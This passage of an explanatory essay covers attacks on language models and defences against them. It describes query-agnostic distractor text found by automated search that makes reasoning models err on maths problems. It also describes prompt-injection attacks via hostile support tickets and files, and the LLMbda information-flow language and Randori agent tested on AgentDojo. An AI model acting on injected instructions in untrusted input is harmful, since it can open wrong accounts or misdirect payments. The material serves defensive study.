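An attacker may also add irrelevant text to a prompt without changing the rest of it. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short texts that make models answer maths problems incorrectly. The texts were query-agnostic, meaning that the same text could follow any problem. The researchers found them with an automated search that tested candidates on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried them on stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

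*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the texts increased the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300 per cent, and that one ordinary sentence more than doubled it. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* describes a tripling of error rates, which would be an increase of 200 per cent. Both figures are relative. If a model originally failed on 2 per cent of problems, a tripling would raise this to 6 per cent and a 300 per cent increase to 8 per cent, so it would still solve most of them.

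The attack matters because an attacker can reuse the same text on different problems instead of searching for a new one each time. A text found on one model also worked on others, so different models' failures are not independent. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

In type-theoretic terms, these are failures of weakening. They also help to explain why tests of irrelevant text give such different results. In Golsefid's experiment, irrelevant sentences did not lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of school maths problems in Bangla, irrelevant details changed the reasoning of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 and often led them to wrong conclusions. Each added detail contained one number and fitted naturally into the problem. The two tests also used different languages and problems,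 so the numbers may not be the only cause of the different results.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 tried to solve a problem using the numbers in irrelevant sentences. Trying to use every number is reasonable in school exercises, which usually contain only the numbers needed. It is harmful in text such as a support ticket, which may include order numbers, dates and telephone extensions.

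Irrelevant documents can cause similar errors when a program retrieves them to help answer a question. In its survey of earlier work, *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to encourage the model to check its references explicitly before answering.

### Whether training for one helps with the other

Training that improves worst-case robustness within one neighbourhood of prompts may not help with natural changes outside it. Training on natural variation can also leave a model open to attack, because an attacker needs to find only one failure. If such training reduces the failure rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent, a neighbourhood of a million variants still contains 1,000 failures.

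The image experiments by Ford and colleagues fit this pattern. Training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attacks, and training on adversarial examples improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures. But both methods made classifiers less accurate on pictures with fog or altered contrast. Under the most severe change of contrast, one classifier was 85.7 per cent accurate after ordinary training and 55.3 per cent accurate after adversarial training. Fog alters a picture far more than the small changes used in adversarial training do, so resistance to those changes need not help with fog.

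Ford and colleagues also recommend testing claimed defences on noisy inputs. Several earlier defences had appeared to work because they hid the gradients that attacks follow, and none of these improved accuracy on noisy inputs. Cooper and colleagues tested the monotone layers only against a gradient-based attack, so a similar check with ordinary typos and paraphrases would be useful.

For language models, the evidence on transfer is much thinner:

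- **From attacks to natural changes.** Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which trains a model against harmful changes to its hidden states, slightly improved results on the worst ordinary paraphrase of each request.
- **From attacks to the same kind of attack.** *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports that a classifier of film reviews resisted hostile additions better after adversarial training. This does not show whether it also became better at handling ordinary variation.
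- **From reasoning training to conflicting instructions.** *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Mu and colleagues on how reliably models keep to an operator's instructions. Reasoning models did better than others, but the gains were uneven.

A good test of transfer must use changes that differ from those in training. *Seirênes* (2026) trains a model against distractions that evolve along with it, then tests the model on reformulated maths problems and on questions with irrelevant sentences. *DAGGER* (2026) trains a model to represent irrelevant facts separately from relevant ones and tests it with many more irrelevant facts than it saw in training. In both papers, a language model writes the irrelevant sentences for the test. These tests can show whether training carries over to new distractions, but an attacker who studies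 the trained model might find weaknesses the tests miss.

### Noninterference

The company could also prevent a hostile ticket from affecting certain results at all. Split the context into a trusted part t, such as the company's instructions, and an untrusted part u, such as the ticket. Let r be a result that the company wants to protect, for example which customer's account the program opens. Noninterference requires that:

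p(r | t, u) = p(r | t, u′), for all u and u′

This is output invariance for r over a neighbourhood that contains every possible content of one part of the context. The definition requires no measure of distance between tickets and no judgement about whether two tickets mean the same thing. If the program opens the right account 95 per cent of the time with an empty ticket, it does so 95 per cent of the time with any ticket, however hostile. This works only if the ticket doesn't affect which account is the right one.

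A single model call cannot guarantee noninterference if the ticket is in its prompt, because the prompt affects the probability of every token. The program has to keep the ticket out of every call that determines r. It also has to prevent indirect influence. Suppose the program asks the model an extra question only when the ticket mentions payroll. The question's presence in the conversation then depends on the ticket and may affect later replies, even if the question quotes nothing from the ticket.

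Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks both kinds of influence. It extends the lambda calculus with operations for talking to a model. Every value carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. The conversation with the model has a label too. A program for the support tickets could work like this:

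1. The program labels the ticket as untrusted.
2. It opens a separate, empty conversation and sends the ticket to the model there. The conversation becomes untrusted, so the reply gets the same label.
3. It closes this conversation and returns to the main one, which has never contained the ticket.
4. Before it opens an account, it checks that the account number is trusted. If the number came from the ticket or from the separate conversation, the program stops.

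LLMbda would also stop the program from sending its extra question about payroll in the main conversation, because whether the program sends it depends on untrusted text and the main conversation is still trusted.

### What LLMbda proves and assumes

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for all programs in the language that don't override labels, including programs that run code written by a model. The proof makes no assumption about how the model responds to hostile text. Any reply in an untrusted conversation is untrusted, whether or not the model followed the attacker's instructions.

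The theorem has to allow for runs that never finish or that a check stops. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities of a visible outcome q with two different tickets, where "visible" excludes anything with the label "untrusted". The theorem is equivalent to:

Σ max(μ₀(q), μ₁(q)) ≤ 1, over all visible outcomes q

Suppose that, given one ticket, the program opens account A with probability 0.60, opens account B with probability 0.30, and otherwise stops. With another ticket, the probabilities for A and B are 0.55 and 0.35. Adding the larger probability for each account gives 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, so the theorem allows this difference. If the second ticket instead gave 0.20 and 0.70, the sum would be 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, which the theorem rules out.

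If the program always finishes, the two distributions are identical. Otherwise, the total variation distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 10 per cent in this example. An attacker may therefore be able to prevent the program from finishing or learn something from whether it finishes. A loop outside the language that keeps restarting the program could accumulate many of these small leaks.

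The proof compares the two real runs with an imaginary one in which an empty value replaces every computation that depends on untrusted data. The imaginary run is the same for both tickets. It produces each visible outcome at least as often as either real run, and its probabilities add up to at most 1. So if we take the larger of the two real probabilities for each outcome, those also add up to at most 1.

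Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems. They apply to the interpreter that actually runs LLMbda programs and calls the model, so there is less risk that the software differs from the theory. The guarantee still depends on several conditions:

- The company must label every source of data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.
- The proofs assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that real external services need a better model.
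- The theorem about the interpreter assumes that each reply is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. A service that secretly remembered other conversations would violate this assumption.
- The program must not relabel untrusted data as trusted.

Many tasks can't meet the last condition, so LLMbda has an operation called `endorse` that changes an untrusted value into a trusted one. Noninterference no longer holds for anything that depends on the endorsed value. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, because LLMbda tracks trust and secrecy separately.

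### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda to measure how much this protection limits a program. A model first writes a plan as code and tests it on an artificial copy of the tools, so that errors and retries don't bring untrusted text into the planning conversation. The finished plan then runs on the test's banking tools. The model can include endorsements in the plan, but only before the agent reads any outside text.

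They used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with nine attacks on each task. They also tested CaMeL, an earlier defence that likewise separates planning from untrusted data, with its security checks on and off. The table gives the share of tasks completed with two of the models:

| System | Model | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% |
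| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori completes about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks. The evidence is weak, because with 16 tasks, the results without an attack have margins of error of about 20 percentage points. Under attack, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 was 12.7 percentage points lower than CaMeL's. The two confidence intervals only just overlap, so this gap is probably not due to chance. The security checks may not explain all of it, since Randori required the models to write plans in a language they had never seen, whereas CaMeL uses a form of Python.

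The comparison is clearer with CaMeL's checks switched on, because they reduced its completion rate by about half. Endorsement seems to account for much of the difference. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement.

Randori resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never use, so writing the plan in advance was enough to defeat it. Both failures came from one combination, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The payment was supposed to depend on the file, so noninterference was the wrong requirement for this task. With endorsement disabled, the attack failed, but the agent could not complete the legitimate task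 either.

The urgency label also has to depend on the ticket, so the company cannot protect it with noninterference either. The company can use constrained decoding to limit the reply to low, medium or high, and then endorse the reply. A hostile ticket could then affect the rest of the program only through a choice among three labels, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The attacker could still get a trivial complaint labelled "high", but could not use the label to pass on an account number or an instruction.
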